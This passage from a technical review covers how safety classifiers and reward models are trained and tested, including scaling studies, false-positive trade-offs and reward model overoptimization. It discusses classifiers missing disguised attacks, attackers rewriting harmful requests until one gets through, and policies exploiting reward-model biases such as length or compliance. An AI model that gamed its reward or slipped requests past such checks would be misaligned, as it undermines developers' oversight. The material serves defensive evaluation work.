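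To compensate, the researchers gave the rarer categories more weight in the loss. Each weight was the square root of the ratio of negative to positive examples, capped at 12, so each self-harm example counted about eight times. They tested the effect on a network with about 4 million parameters, running each setting once.

| Training set | Average F1 over seven categories | F1 on self-harm | Harmful prompts blocked (%) | Harmless prompts flagged (%) |
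|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75,022 prompts, weighted | 0.42 | 0.57 | 48.7 | 16.7 |
| 75,022 prompts, unweighted | 0.25 | 0.20 | 26.0 | 9.0 |
| 97,354 prompts, weighted | 0.43 | 0.65 | 50.0 | 19.3 |

Giving harmful prompts more weight in training made far more difference than adding 22,332 prompts, but some of that gain might have been possible without retraining. In a well-calibrated classifier, a weight of w multiplies the predicted odds of harm by w. At a threshold of 0.5, the weighted classifier therefore flags any prompt whose original probability was above 1/(1 + w), or 0.11 for a weight of eight. Lowering the unweighted classifier's threshold to that value would have much the same effect. All the classifiers were tested at a threshold of 0.5, so the results don't show whether weighting produced a better classifier or just one that flags more prompts.

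### Anthropic's scaling experiment

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tests the effect of size most directly. It describes Anthropic's first classifiers of this kind, one of which reads the user's input and the other the chatbot's output. A language model generates the training data by writing harmful and harmless examples from a list of forbidden and permitted topics. The researchers then create variations by translating, paraphrasing or otherwise transforming these examples.

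The researchers ran the scaling experiment on chemical weapons. They trained classifiers from five sizes of model in the Claude 3 Sonnet series, with the same amount of data and the same training settings. With false positives kept within fixed limits, the share of attacks detected rose consistently with model size. They then tuned Claude 3.5 Haiku on subsets of the data, and the larger subsets gave substantially better detection. Adding more kinds of transformation also generally helped, in a test that used a quarter of the training tokens.

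Larger input classifiers also had a smaller generalization gap, which is the difference in performance between attacks that resemble the training data and attacks built with techniques absent from it. If the extra parameters had mostly memorized training examples, the gap should have widened with size.

Output classifiers did better on the supposedly unfamiliar attacks than on the familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues give two likely reasons. Only the inputs were unfamiliar, so the chatbot's answers may have closely resembled those in the training data. The unfamiliar attacks also tended to make the chatbot give worse answers, which were probably easier to recognise as suspicious. A test set can therefore be new to one classifier in a system but not to another.

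Anthropic doesn't disclose the five sizes, so outsiders can't calculate the gain per doubling or the number of parameters per example. The size and data tests used different series of models, so unlike the reward model experiments, they can't be used to estimate how much extra data would make up for a smaller model. The researchers kept the training settings fixed, so part of the trend may come from a learning rate that suited some sizes better.

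The paper also reports that the finished system flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those from GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. At the same detection rate, larger classifiers generally flagged fewer harmless chemistry questions than smaller ones. Telling a legitimate question from a dangerous one takes some knowledge of chemistry, and a larger pretrained model has more of it.

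Adding synthetic harmless examples of permitted topics improved robustness by more than 40%, even though the training set already had a fixed pool of harmless text. Developers set the classifier's threshold based on how it scores harmless text, so better harmless examples allow a lower threshold, which catches more attacks.

Better data can outweigh a smaller model. Anthropic's prototype used classifiers tuned from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and refused about 44% of real traffic. Anthropic later built classifiers for the same topics from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, using improved methods that included more training data, more transformations, many more harmless topics and new thresholds. The new classifiers had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% and stopped more of a sample of attacks that testers had used on the prototype. The testers had never attacked the new version directly, so the comparison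 probably favours it, but that could hardly explain such a large fall in refusals.

Even Anthropic's measurements of false positives are based on small counts. The rise of 0.38 percentage points in refusals, mentioned earlier, comes from 5,000 real conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. The true increase could plausibly be between 0.2 and 0.55 points. Comparing two classifiers at rates this low would take tens of thousands of conversations.

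### Small classifiers and false alarms

da Cruz Filho and colleagues compared their small classifiers with the 8-billion-parameter model that had labelled the training data. The two F1 columns average over the seven categories, on a standard test and on one with adversarial wording. Both tests contain only harmful prompts, so the researchers measured false positives on 600 separate harmless ones, many of them chosen because they look harmful.

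| Model | Parameters | F1, standard test | F1, adversarial test | Harmless prompts flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 0.556 | 0.588 | 4.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1 billion | 0.545 | 0.598 | 11.5 |
| Qwen2.5 with an adapter | 500 million | 0.503 | 0.568 | 3.8 |
| DistilBERT | 66 million | 0.500 | 0.618 | 10.3 |
| MiniLM | 22 million | 0.499 | 0.596 | 20.7 |
| TextCNN | 4 million | 0.451 | 0.502 | 20.8 |
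| Logistic regression on word and letter sequences | not given | 0.529 | 0.533 | 25.2 |

Increasing the parameter count from 22 million to 500 million barely changed F1 on the standard test, but it cut the share of harmless prompts flagged from 20.7% to 3.8%. The classifier that only counts words and letter sequences had a higher F1 than every neural network the researchers trained, but it flagged a quarter of the harmless prompts, so a developer who looked only at F1 would have chosen the least usable model in the table.

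The models also differ in how readily they flag anything. At the researchers' threshold of 0.5, DistilBERT blocked 77.1% of harmful prompts, the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 73.6% and the Qwen model 70.8%. A standard calculation can roughly correct for this. If the scores for harmful and harmless prompts both follow normal distributions with the same spread, the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is

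separation = z(detection rate) + z(1 − false-positive rate),

where z converts a probability to the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. The separation is 2.3 for both Qwen and Llama Guard, and 2.0 for DistilBERT. With a threshold strict enough to flag only 4.8% of harmless prompts, DistilBERT would block about 63% of harmful ones, ten points fewer than Llama Guard. So DistilBERT's high detection rate came from flagging more, whereas the Qwen model appears to match a model 16 times its size.

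With 600 harmless prompts, the Qwen model's false-positive rate has a 95% interval from 2.3% to 5.3%, so the test can't show whether its rate is higher or lower than that of the larger Llama Guard. The Qwen model was also trained on Llama Guard's labels, which pass on some of what the larger model learned. Its result is therefore good evidence that a small model can imitate a large one on this task, but a small model trained on 75,000 labels from ordinary annotators might not do as well. The networks also differ in design and pretraining, so parameter count alone may not explain the fall in false positives.

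### From 1 billion to 8 billion parameters

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) offer a cleaner comparison in *REALGUARD*, with models of three sizes trained on the same 127,544 examples. They started from GuardReasoner, a family of classifiers that write out their reasoning before giving a label, and replaced the written reasoning with a few steps of computation on the model's internal activations, which is much faster. As a control, they also trained GuardReasoner models to give labels directly. The table shows F1 averaged over three tasks (detecting harmful requests, detecting harmful responses and recognising refusals) and includes their results for Qwen3Guard.

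| Classifier | Smallest (%) | Middle (%) | Largest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| REALGUARD (1, 3 and 8 billion) | 82.9 | 84.3 | 84.9 |
| GuardReasoner (1, 3 and 8 billion) | 81.7 | 82.5 | 84.0 |
| Labels only (1, 3 and 8 billion) | 81.5 | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6, 4 and 8 billion) | 83.0 | 84.5 | 84.5 |

REALGUARD gained about 0.9 points per doubling from 1 to 3 billion parameters and 0.4 from 3 to 8 billion. These gains are small but probably real, since scores varied by only 0.1 to 0.2 points across three training runs. Neither the label-only control nor Qwen3Guard improved between its middle and largest sizes.

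The two families that reason before answering kept improving, possibly because the extra information in written explanations gives a larger model more to learn. The control doesn't test this properly, because all of its models had already learned from written reasoning before the researchers trained them on labels alone. The control also had only one run at each size.

The threshold can matter more than model size. Qwen3Guard has a middle category for controversial text, which an evaluator can count as either harmful or safe. For the smallest model, counting it as safe raised F1 on requests from 74.0% to 80.7%. With controversial text still counted as safe, increasing the model from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters added only three more points. On responses, counting controversial text as harmful gave the better score at every size, so no single setting was best for both tasks.

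### When more data or a larger model adds little

*Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues at Apple, 2025) compared a 300-million-parameter model with the 7-billion-parameter Mistral-7B. The small model scored higher on WildGuard's test prompts, with an F1 of 79.3% against 73.5%. On ToxicChat, it scored 23.1% against 20.7%.

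This is weak evidence that size doesn't matter. The ToxicChat scores are so low that neither model seems to have learned the task, and the small model reached 68.6% after better data preparation. The researchers used the same learning rate for both models, with different batch sizes. They later used a fifth of that rate to tune a Mistral model the same size as the larger classifier to generate training examples, so the larger classifier may have been badly trained.

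The same team trained the small model with increasing amounts of synthetic data. The table gives F1 on two of their test sets.

| Synthetic examples | ToxicChat (%) | WildGuard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original data) | 49.2 | 82.9 |
| 100,000 | 58.9 | 77.6 |
| 200,000 | 58.1 | 81.3 |
| 500,000 | 56.0 | 79.6 |
| 1 million | 55.4 | 85.5 |

Ten times as many examples lowered F1 on ToxicChat by 3.5 points and raised it on WildGuard by 7.9, with a dip at an intermediate size. Filtering worked much better than adding examples. When Ilin and colleagues kept only the synthetic prompts that closely resembled real ToxicChat prompts, F1 on ToxicChat rose to 77%, from 55% with all one million prompts. Some of that gain may be specific to ToxicChat, since the filter chose prompts similar to it. A developer can use the same method with a sample of real traffic, so that the training data resembles the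 prompts the classifier will receive in use.

A small dataset can be enough to train a classifier to detect obvious harm. In *PSRT*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2025) tuned four models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on 8,000 prompts, half of them harmful. All four detected about 97% of plainly harmful requests, but only 56% to 73% of harmful requests that attackers had disguised. The lower detection rate on disguised requests suggests that more data would be worth paying for.

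The researchers then trained a short sequence of artificial tokens to replace each model's written reasoning, again on the same 8,000 prompts. This adds about a million trainable parameters, or 125 per prompt, and leaves the network unchanged. Detection of plainly harmful requests changed by less than one percentage point in every model, but detection of disguised requests rose by 24 points for the model based on Qwen and fell by 12 for the one based on Llama. Zhao and colleagues used 40,000 prompts for the same step with the GuardReasoner models, but those models had already trained on a much larger dataset, so the results don't show how much the additional prompts helped.

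### A test in which smaller models scored higher

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten open safety classifiers on 1,445 prompts, about two-thirds of them harmful. In two families, the smaller model was more accurate. Young suggests that smaller models may overfit less and generalize better. The table also includes the separation, calculated with the formula above, to reduce the effect of each model's threshold.

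| Model | Accuracy (%) | Harmful prompts flagged (%) | Harmless prompts passed (%) | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 59.9 | 57.6 | 64.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 48.4 | 21.8 | 97.3 | 1.1 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 62.4 | 44.9 | 94.3 | 1.5 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 54.7 | 32.2 | 95.9 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 85.3 | 82.0 | 91.2 | 2.3 |

The result for Llama Guard comes from the threshold and the mix of prompts. The small model flagged 36% of harmless prompts, which lowers accuracy only slightly on a test made up mostly of harmful ones. If 99% of the prompts had been harmless, as in ordinary traffic, the small model's accuracy would have been about 64% and the large model's about 97%. The large model also separates harmful from harmless prompts about twice as well. If its threshold were loosened until it also flagged 36% of harmless prompts, it would catch roughly 78% of harmful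 ones, compared with the small model's 58%.

For ShieldGemma, the smaller model keeps a slight lead after this correction. But its accuracy ranged from 49% to 69% depending on the wording of the instructions around each prompt, and Young didn't test the larger model with different wordings. In the benchmark by Wu and colleagues described earlier, the larger ShieldGemma scored 11 points higher on F1. Because the two tests gave opposite rankings, the choice of prompts and instructions probably matters more for this family than the difference in size.

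Differences between families are larger still. Qwen3Guard 8B and Llama Guard 3 8B are the same size, but their accuracies differ by 37 points. They have different base models, training data, definitions of harm and thresholds, so ranking all ten models by size would show little about the effect of extra parameters.

Young also wrote 145 new prompts. Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the 1,300 published prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. With so few new prompts, the second figure has a margin of error of about eight points, far too small to explain the drop. Qwen3Guard may have been trained on some of the published prompts or on similar ones. The new prompts may also be harder, since Young designed them to get past classifiers. Young acknowledges that the test can't show which explanation is right.

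A smaller drop in accuracy can reflect the mix of prompts or low initial accuracy rather than better generalization. Nearly 40% of the published prompts are harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones, so a model that rarely flags anything loses accuracy on the new set even if it detects harm equally well in both. Llama Guard 3 8B lost 26 points this way. Its totals imply that its detection rate hardly changed, from about 22% of the harmful published prompts to between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones. For Qwen3Guard, the same calculation gives a fall from 91% to between 29% and 36%, so it did get worse at detecting harm. The two models with the smallest drops, Llama Guard 3 1B and a 5-billion-parameter model from IBM, had little accuracy to lose because each flagged more than a third of harmless prompts and only 50% to 58% of harmful ones.

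### Sizes and training sets

The table lists the sizes and training sets that researchers report for their own classifiers. Sizes are total parameter counts, including weights that stayed frozen during training.

| Classifier | Parameters | Training examples | Parameters per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCNN (da Cruz Filho and colleagues) | 4 million | 75,022 | 53 |
| DistilBERT (da Cruz Filho and colleagues) | 66 million | 75,022 | 880 |
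| Qwen2.5 with an adapter (da Cruz Filho and colleagues) | 500 million | 75,022 | 6,700 |
| Apple's small model (Ilin and colleagues) | 300 million | 100,000 to 1 million synthetic | 300 to 3,000 |
| REALGUARD (Liu and colleagues) | 1 billion | 127,544 | 7,800 |
| REALGUARD (Liu and colleagues) | 8 billion | 127,544 | 63,000 |
| Reasoning classifiers (Zhao and colleagues) | 8 to 9 billion | 8,000 | about 1 million |

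The number of parameters per training example varies by a factor of almost 20,000, and the classifiers with the highest ratios don't show the collapse that a strict counting rule would predict. A developer can use the table to find a precedent for a planned size, but not to determine which ratio is best, because the researchers used different tests and thresholds. The row counts also aren't effective sample sizes, since a fifth of Apple's million prompts are paraphrases of existing ones.

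The most useful comparison for a developer choosing between two classifier sizes is how well each detects kinds of attack absent from training, when both are trained on the same data with separately tuned learning rates and their thresholds are set to give the same false-positive rate on several thousand harmless prompts. None of these papers fully provides this comparison.

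## Checking for overfitting that held-out accuracy misses

A model can become overconfident or learn to recognise which chatbot wrote a response without its held-out accuracy changing. Held-out accuracy also misses high scores for bad responses of a kind that the test set lacks. Five checks catch most of these problems. The later ones take more work, so it makes sense to run them in this order.

| Check | Sign of overfitting | First remedy |
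|---|---|---|
| Training and validation loss by epoch | Validation loss rises while training loss keeps falling | Keep the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss |
| Calibration | The model is right less often than its probabilities imply | Rescale the scores or train for fewer epochs |
| Agreement across runs | Runs with similar accuracy rank the same responses differently | Label the examples on which they disagree |
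| Splits by prompt, annotator, source model and date | Error is much higher on groups absent from training | Add more varied groups |
| Behaviour under optimization | Scores keep rising while independent judges see no improvement | Stop earlier and label the new responses |

### Training and validation loss by epoch

Validation loss can reveal overfitting that accuracy misses. Suppose a reward model ranks 70 of 100 held-out comparisons correctly and gives each of its choices a probability of 70%. Its average loss is 0.61. If further training raises those probabilities to 95% without changing any ranking, accuracy is still 70%, but the loss rises to 0.93 because confident mistakes increase the loss much more.

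Developers often train reward models for one epoch because validation loss tends to rise after that. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, trace the problem to responses that appear in very few comparisons. In their example, response A has a true reward of 1, and B and C each have a true reward of 0. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people prefer A to either of the others 73% of the time. The dataset has 1,000 comparisons of A with B but only one of A with C.

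The 1,000 comparisons give a good estimate of the difference between A and B. C appears in only one comparison, so the training loss keeps falling however far the winner's score rises above the loser's. C wins in 27% of such datasets, and a fully trained model then scores C far above A. A policy trained on those scores would choose C.

This reward model has three parameters, one score per response, and an average of over 300 comparisons per parameter. It easily passes the counting rules, but only one comparison determines C's score. A dataset can therefore be large enough for a model overall but too small for some of what the model learns.

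Stopping early helps because rare examples have had little effect by then. Zhu and colleagues show that after one training step from equal scores, the responses rank by net wins (wins minus losses). If A beats B in 731 of 1,000 comparisons and loses its only comparison with C, A still ranks first with 461 net wins, ahead of C with 1 and B with −462. One epoch on a real dataset takes many steps, but each example affects the model only once.

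The researchers also trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, using labels from a 6-billion-parameter reward model. Standard training began to overfit after one or two epochs. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) later found a similar pattern with human labels, with the best validation results after one epoch on both of their datasets. After three epochs, accuracy had fallen from 65% to 63% on one and from 72% to 69% on the other.

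In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used reward models to improve responses. Training the reward model for four epochs gave the same result as training it for one, but one epoch on four times as much data gave a substantially better result. The labels had no random mistakes, which may be why repeating them did no harm.

One epoch is therefore a sensible default for a fully tuned reward model, but probes can tolerate many more, and training on a small dataset may need several to provide enough updates. The developer can save a checkpoint several times per epoch and keep the one with the lowest validation loss. The validation data should include unfamiliar examples, because ordinary validation loss was misleading for the partly retrained classifiers described earlier.

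Zhu and colleagues propose softening the labels as a way to train for longer. After each epoch, they replace each label with a mixture of the old label and the model's prediction:

new label = 0.3 × old label + 0.7 × predicted probability.

If the label is 1 and the model predicts 0.6, the new label is 0.72. The prediction stays near 0.5 for rare kinds of comparison, so the label moves towards 0.5 and has less effect on the scores. For common kinds, the model learns the real preference before the labels change much.

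With this method, the test loss kept falling where standard training had begun to overfit. A policy trained on the resulting scores also kept improving, while one trained on the standard scores got worse after a few thousand steps. But the labels came from another model, so the method may work less well with human labels. In the paper's simplified mathematical model, endless training would move every label to 0.5, so a developer still needs validation data to decide when to stop.

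### Calibration

The developer can check calibration by grouping held-out predictions by confidence and comparing each group's average probability with the share of its predictions that are correct. If a reward model gives the choices in one group an average probability of 95% but only 75% of them are right, it is overconfident. With 200 comparisons in the group, the standard error of the 75% is about 3 points, so a 20-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

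Wrong test labels can produce a similar gap because they make an accurate model look worse than it is. Relabelling a sample from the most confident group shows whether the model or the labels are wrong.

The usual correction divides every score by the single number that minimizes cross-entropy on validation data. A probability of 95% corresponds to a score difference of 2.94, and 75% corresponds to 1.10, so the divisor in this example would be about 2.7. Gao and colleagues rescaled their reward models similarly.

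Rescaling doesn't change the order of the responses or a safety classifier's detection rate at a given false-positive rate. It helps when a developer reads the score as a probability, averages it with another model's score or subtracts a penalty from it. A single divisor can't fix overconfidence that affects only one kind of text, such as long answers, so the developer should also check calibration separately for important groups.

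### Agreement across runs

Two reward models with 70% accuracy can be right about different comparisons. Measuring how often two training runs disagree requires no labels, so the developer can do it even on responses from a newly trained policy.

Suppose five runs have similar held-out accuracy but disagree on 8% of held-out comparisons and on 25% of comparisons between the new policy's responses. Their held-out accuracy is weak evidence of how well they score the new responses, because the training data leave many of those scores undetermined. Labeling the responses on which the runs disagree would be more useful than labeling a random sample.

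Changing only the random seed misses some errors. In the example with responses A, B and C, every run on the same unlucky dataset would eventually prefer C. To detect this, the developer has to redraw the training data as well. If each run draws its comparisons at random with replacement, about 37% of the runs will leave out the single comparison with C. Those runs have no data favoring C, so the developer will see them disagree with the runs that include it.

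### What reward models memorize

Verhoeven and colleagues used repeated training runs to measure what a reward model learns from each individual comparison. Their measure, counterfactual memorization, is

memorization = average P(correct) when the comparison is in the training set − average P(correct) when it is held out,

where P(correct) is the probability that the model gives to the response people preferred. If this averages 0.95 in runs that include a comparison and 0.40 in runs that don't, the memorization is 0.55. For a comparison with averages of 0.97 and 0.94, it is only 0.03, because the model can learn the right answer from other examples. The average over the whole dataset is a kind of generalization gap, measured in probability.

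The researchers used two datasets of human preferences. PRISM has about 57,900 comparisons from 1,400 people, who rated responses from 21 language models. The second, from the Community Alignment dataset, has 137,000 comparisons from about 770 people, who compared responses from a single language model. For each dataset, the researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter reward model 25 times. Each comparison was in the training set for 20 runs and held out of the other five. In each run, a person's comparisons were either all in the training set or all held out, so the model couldn't learn someone's preferences in training and apply them to that person's held-out comparisons.

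The adapter had 22.5 million parameters, enough to store all the training labels more than a hundred times over by the earlier capacity estimates. It was deliberately trained for three epochs, although one gave the best validation results, so the experiment shows what a reward model memorizes when trained for too long. Most comparisons had high probabilities whether or not they were in the training set, and few were strongly memorized.

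Memorization was highest for comparisons in which people strongly preferred one response. The researchers had expected a good reward model to memorize difficult cases and handle easy ones like these by general rules. For PRISM, the training loss included a term that favored larger score differences on those comparisons, which may explain part of the result. The other dataset showed the same pattern, though its loss had no such term.

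The reward models also learned shortcuts from the way each dataset was built. In PRISM, the strongest predictor of memorization was which language model wrote the responses. The reward models favoured the language models that people usually preferred and had to memorize the comparisons in which a less popular one won. In the other dataset, memorization was high for people with no more than a secondary education. Their prompts covered much the same topics as everyone else's, but nearly all of these people had joined in a second round of recruitment, so the reward models may have learned something specific to that round.

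The models also tended to favour longer responses and responses that did what the user asked when judging new comparisons. They had to memorize cases in which people preferred a short answer or a refusal. In safety training, a reward model with a bias towards compliance might reward a policy for complying with an unfamiliar harmful request.

A smaller set of runs on PRISM with a 3-billion-parameter model gave similar results. The larger model's memorization scores were slightly higher than the smaller model's and strongly correlated with them, but it performed little better on held-out comparisons. Two sizes aren't enough to predict the behaviour of much larger models. The features the researchers measured explained only 39% of the variation in memorization on PRISM and 33% on the other dataset. These are correlations, so other properties of the comparisons may be the real causes.

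The full experiment takes the equivalent of 60 passes through each dataset. A developer can run a rough version in the equivalent of four passes by training five times for one epoch, leaving out a different fifth of the annotators each time. Each comparison is then in the training set for four runs and held out of one. Five runs are too few to judge individual comparisons, but averages over hundreds of comparisons can show whether the model memorizes more from one annotator group or source model than from another.

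### Splits by prompt, annotator, source model and date

A random split puts the same annotators and source models in both the training and test sets, so a shortcut can raise accuracy on both. Holding out whole groups exposes different shortcuts:

- Holding out prompts shows whether the model has memorized which answers people liked for particular questions.
- Holding out annotators shows whether it has learned the tastes of a few people who labelled a large share of the data.
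- Holding out a source model shows whether it recognises that model's style. For a safety classifier, the source might be the language model that wrote the synthetic prompts.
- Holding out the most recent examples shows how well it copes with new topics and attacks. This matters most for safety classifiers, given the sharp fall in one open classifier's accuracy on unpublished prompts.

Some groups are harder than others, so a lower score on a held-out group doesn't prove that the model relied on a shortcut. A fairer test compares two models on the same test set. The developer sets aside 1,000 comparisons involving one chatbot, then trains the first model on data that includes the chatbot's other responses and the second on the same number of comparisons with none of its responses. If the first model scores 72% on the test set and the second scores 65%, seven points of the first model's accuracy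 depend on having seen that chatbot's style.

These splits can also change the choice of model size. If a larger model does better on a random split but no better on unseen annotators and source models, the extra parameters are probably fitting features specific to the dataset. The developer should choose the model size based on the results for unseen groups. To reduce the model's reliance on shortcuts, the developer can collect data from more sources and ensure that each source supplies both preferred and rejected responses.

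Another way to find shortcuts is to edit the responses. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses simple rules to neutralize features such as formatting, wordiness and tone in preferred responses without changing the main content. If an edit greatly changes the score difference or reverses the ranking, the reward model is relying on style. *DynaCF* measures these changes repeatedly during training and gives the affected comparisons less weight in the loss.

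The method raised accuracy on the hard part of the benchmark RM-Bench, where style is a poor guide to quality, from 41.3% to 50.0% for a reward model with 4 billion parameters and from 49.8% to 54.4% for one with 8 billion. Guessing would give 50%, so the smaller model did worse than chance after standard training. Accuracy barely changed on the easy part, so an ordinary test set could miss the problem.

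When the researchers measured sensitivity to style only once, before training, the smaller model's overall accuracy fell from 69.0% to 66.4%. At that stage the model hadn't learned which features to rely on, so the weights penalized the wrong comparisons. The method had less effect on the larger model, whose overall score on another benchmark, RewardBench 2, rose only from 67.9% to 68.0%.

### Behaviour under optimization

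The most demanding test of a reward model is to train a policy on its scores or have it choose the best of n responses, because both methods favour responses that the reward model overrates. In the founding experiment on this problem, Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers to supply the "true" score. They trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 comparisons it had labelled, then used those models to improve a policy with 1.2 billion parameters.

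They measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two policies give to the same responses. With d as the square root of this divergence, the true reward, relative to the starting policy, followed

best of n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

The coefficient α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly further optimization reverses it. For best-of-n sampling, the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the true reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. The reinforcement learning formula for true reward probably fails very close to the starting policy, where it predicts an infinitely steep rise.

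Choosing the best of n responses gives a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. The table uses the first formula with α = 1 and two invented values of β.

| Responses to choose from | KL divergence | True reward, β = 0.25 | True reward, β = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| 256 | 4.5 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 | 1.16 |

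Lowering β by a fifth raises the peak by 25% and moves it from about 150 responses to about 1,400. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000 responses.

Larger reward models were more robust to overoptimization. With comparisons fixed at 90,000, β fell smoothly as parameters increased. The largest model had about 33,000 parameters per comparison and the smallest had about 33. Overoptimization was worst in the smallest model, even though it would have been the safest choice under a rule based on counting parameters per comparison.

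Above the threshold of about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size improved with more data, and larger ones generally improved faster. Larger models didn't need much less data to pass the threshold, although the researchers say that some of OpenAI's internal results disagree. They also found weak evidence that reward models with the same validation loss are equally robust, regardless of their size and the amount of training data. Validation loss is therefore useful for initial screening, but it can't replace a test under optimization.

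Gao and colleagues suggest two causes for the difference between the reward model's score and the true reward. One is random error. If the score is the true reward plus independent noise with the same variance, and both are normally distributed, then on average only half of any increase in the score is real. But the true reward still rises, so this noise can't explain why it later falls. The other cause is that the policy starts writing responses unlike any in the training data. For example, longer answers may have been better in the comparisons, and the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

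The experiment probably understates how severe overoptimization is in practice. The reward models and the model that produced the true score came from the same family of networks, so they may make the same errors, and the experiment can't measure how far the true score differs from what people want.

A developer can run a small version of this check without training a policy. The developer generates 256 responses to each of several hundred prompts, has the reward model choose the best of 4, 16, 64 and 256, and asks people to compare each choice with a random response. If people's preference for the chosen responses stops growing at 64 while the reward model's scores keep rising, the useful limit is near 64. Reinforcement learning needs a separate test because it moves the policy much further from its starting point for the same gain. A smaller policy may be adequate for that test, since Gao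 and colleagues found that quality peaked at almost the same distance from the starting point for policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters.

Attackers can put similar pressure on safety classifiers by rewriting a harmful request until one version gets through. If each rewrite has an independent 2% chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts succeeds 87% of the time. The developer should therefore plot the share of harmful requests the classifier stops against the number of rewrites allowed, counting only rewrites that still obtain harmful help.

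### What the September 2026 scaling law changes

The formulas of Gao and colleagues don't include the amount of training data, and their coefficients changed less regularly with data than with model size. The experiment by Aouad and colleagues described earlier addresses that gap. With the policy's distance included, their limit on the gain in true reward is

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

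where K is the KL divergence and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. As before, M is the number of comparisons and σ is the spread of true rewards. At short distances K is the smaller term, so the limit rises with √K, which is Gao and colleagues' d. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further can't raise the limit, because the comparisons contain no more information to exploit.

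The useful distance grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so buying ten times as many labels doesn't allow ten times as much optimization. Aouad and colleagues prove an upper limit and a level that a suitable method can reach. Together, these imply that doubling the comparisons lets a developer choose from roughly 1.4 to 2 times as many responses. Nobody knows p for a real dataset, so the formula can't give the actual number.

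The measured peaks fitted the predicted √(log M) far better than M or √M, but its small advantage over log M is less certain. With clean labels, statistical tests favoured √(log M) over log M for the two larger models but couldn't distinguish between them for the smallest. With noisy labels, log M fitted the smallest model's results very slightly better, and the researchers report no test for the largest model. The close fit from 600 comparisons upwards also makes a general threshold near 2,000 unlikely.

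The newer law describes how high the peak can be but not how quickly quality falls after it, so it doesn't replace the older formulas. Aouad and colleagues used the true reward to find each peak, which a developer can't do. They tested best-of-n selection and an idealized version of reinforcement learning that reweights existing responses, so it is still unclear how well the law describes a policy that someone actually trains.

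### Ensembles, early stopping and fresh labels

Early stopping is the simplest remedy for overoptimization. It keeps the policy near its peak true reward but can't raise that peak, and the developer needs people or an independent model to find it. Many developers also reduce the reward as the policy's KL divergence from the initial policy grows. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty had much the same effect as early stopping and didn't measurably improve true reward at a given KL divergence, although they warn that the result may depend on the training settings.

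An ensemble averages the scores of several reward models. If their errors have equal variance and a correlation of ρ, averaging k models leaves a fraction

ρ + (1 − ρ)/k

of the error variance. With a correlation of 0.5, five models leave 60% of it, and no number of models can leave less than half. Models trained on the same comparisons from the same base network are likely to share shortcuts such as a preference for length, so averaging won't remove them. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which ensembles reduced overoptimization, including one that found they didn't eliminate it.

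The developer can also subtract a penalty from a response's score when the models disagree, which discourages the policy from producing responses that the data cover poorly. Zhu and colleagues tested a related correction in a small simulation, lowering the scores of responses with few comparisons. The corrected method still overfitted, possibly because the scores had no upper limit and a fixed penalty can't offset an arbitrarily large error. An ensemble also multiplies the computation needed to score every response, so using the same computation for one larger reward model may work better.

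Fresh labels address the cause more directly. The developer trains the policy a short distance, collects comparisons between its new responses, retrains the reward model and repeats. If α and β stay the same in every round and the distances add up, Gao and colleagues' formula implies that splitting a total distance d into k rounds adds βd log k to the true reward. At the total distance where a single round would peak, four rounds would give about 2.4 times the gain. This estimate is probably optimistic because it assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first, and Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when the rounds become very short.

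The limit found by Aouad and colleagues assumes that the developer chooses which responses to compare without knowing anything about their quality. Fresh labels break that assumption because the policy has already moved towards responses that score well. Fresh labels may therefore be more useful than the same number of extra labels on the original responses, but neither experiment tested this.

Most projects should use early stopping from the start because it adds little work beyond the checks themselves. If the true reward peaks too early, the developer should label the policy's own responses next, and a few retrained models can help choose which ones. A full ensemble makes most sense when the models disagree often and new labels are slow or expensive to collect. After each round of labeling, the developer has to repeat the test under optimization, because the new reward model will have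 different weaknesses.
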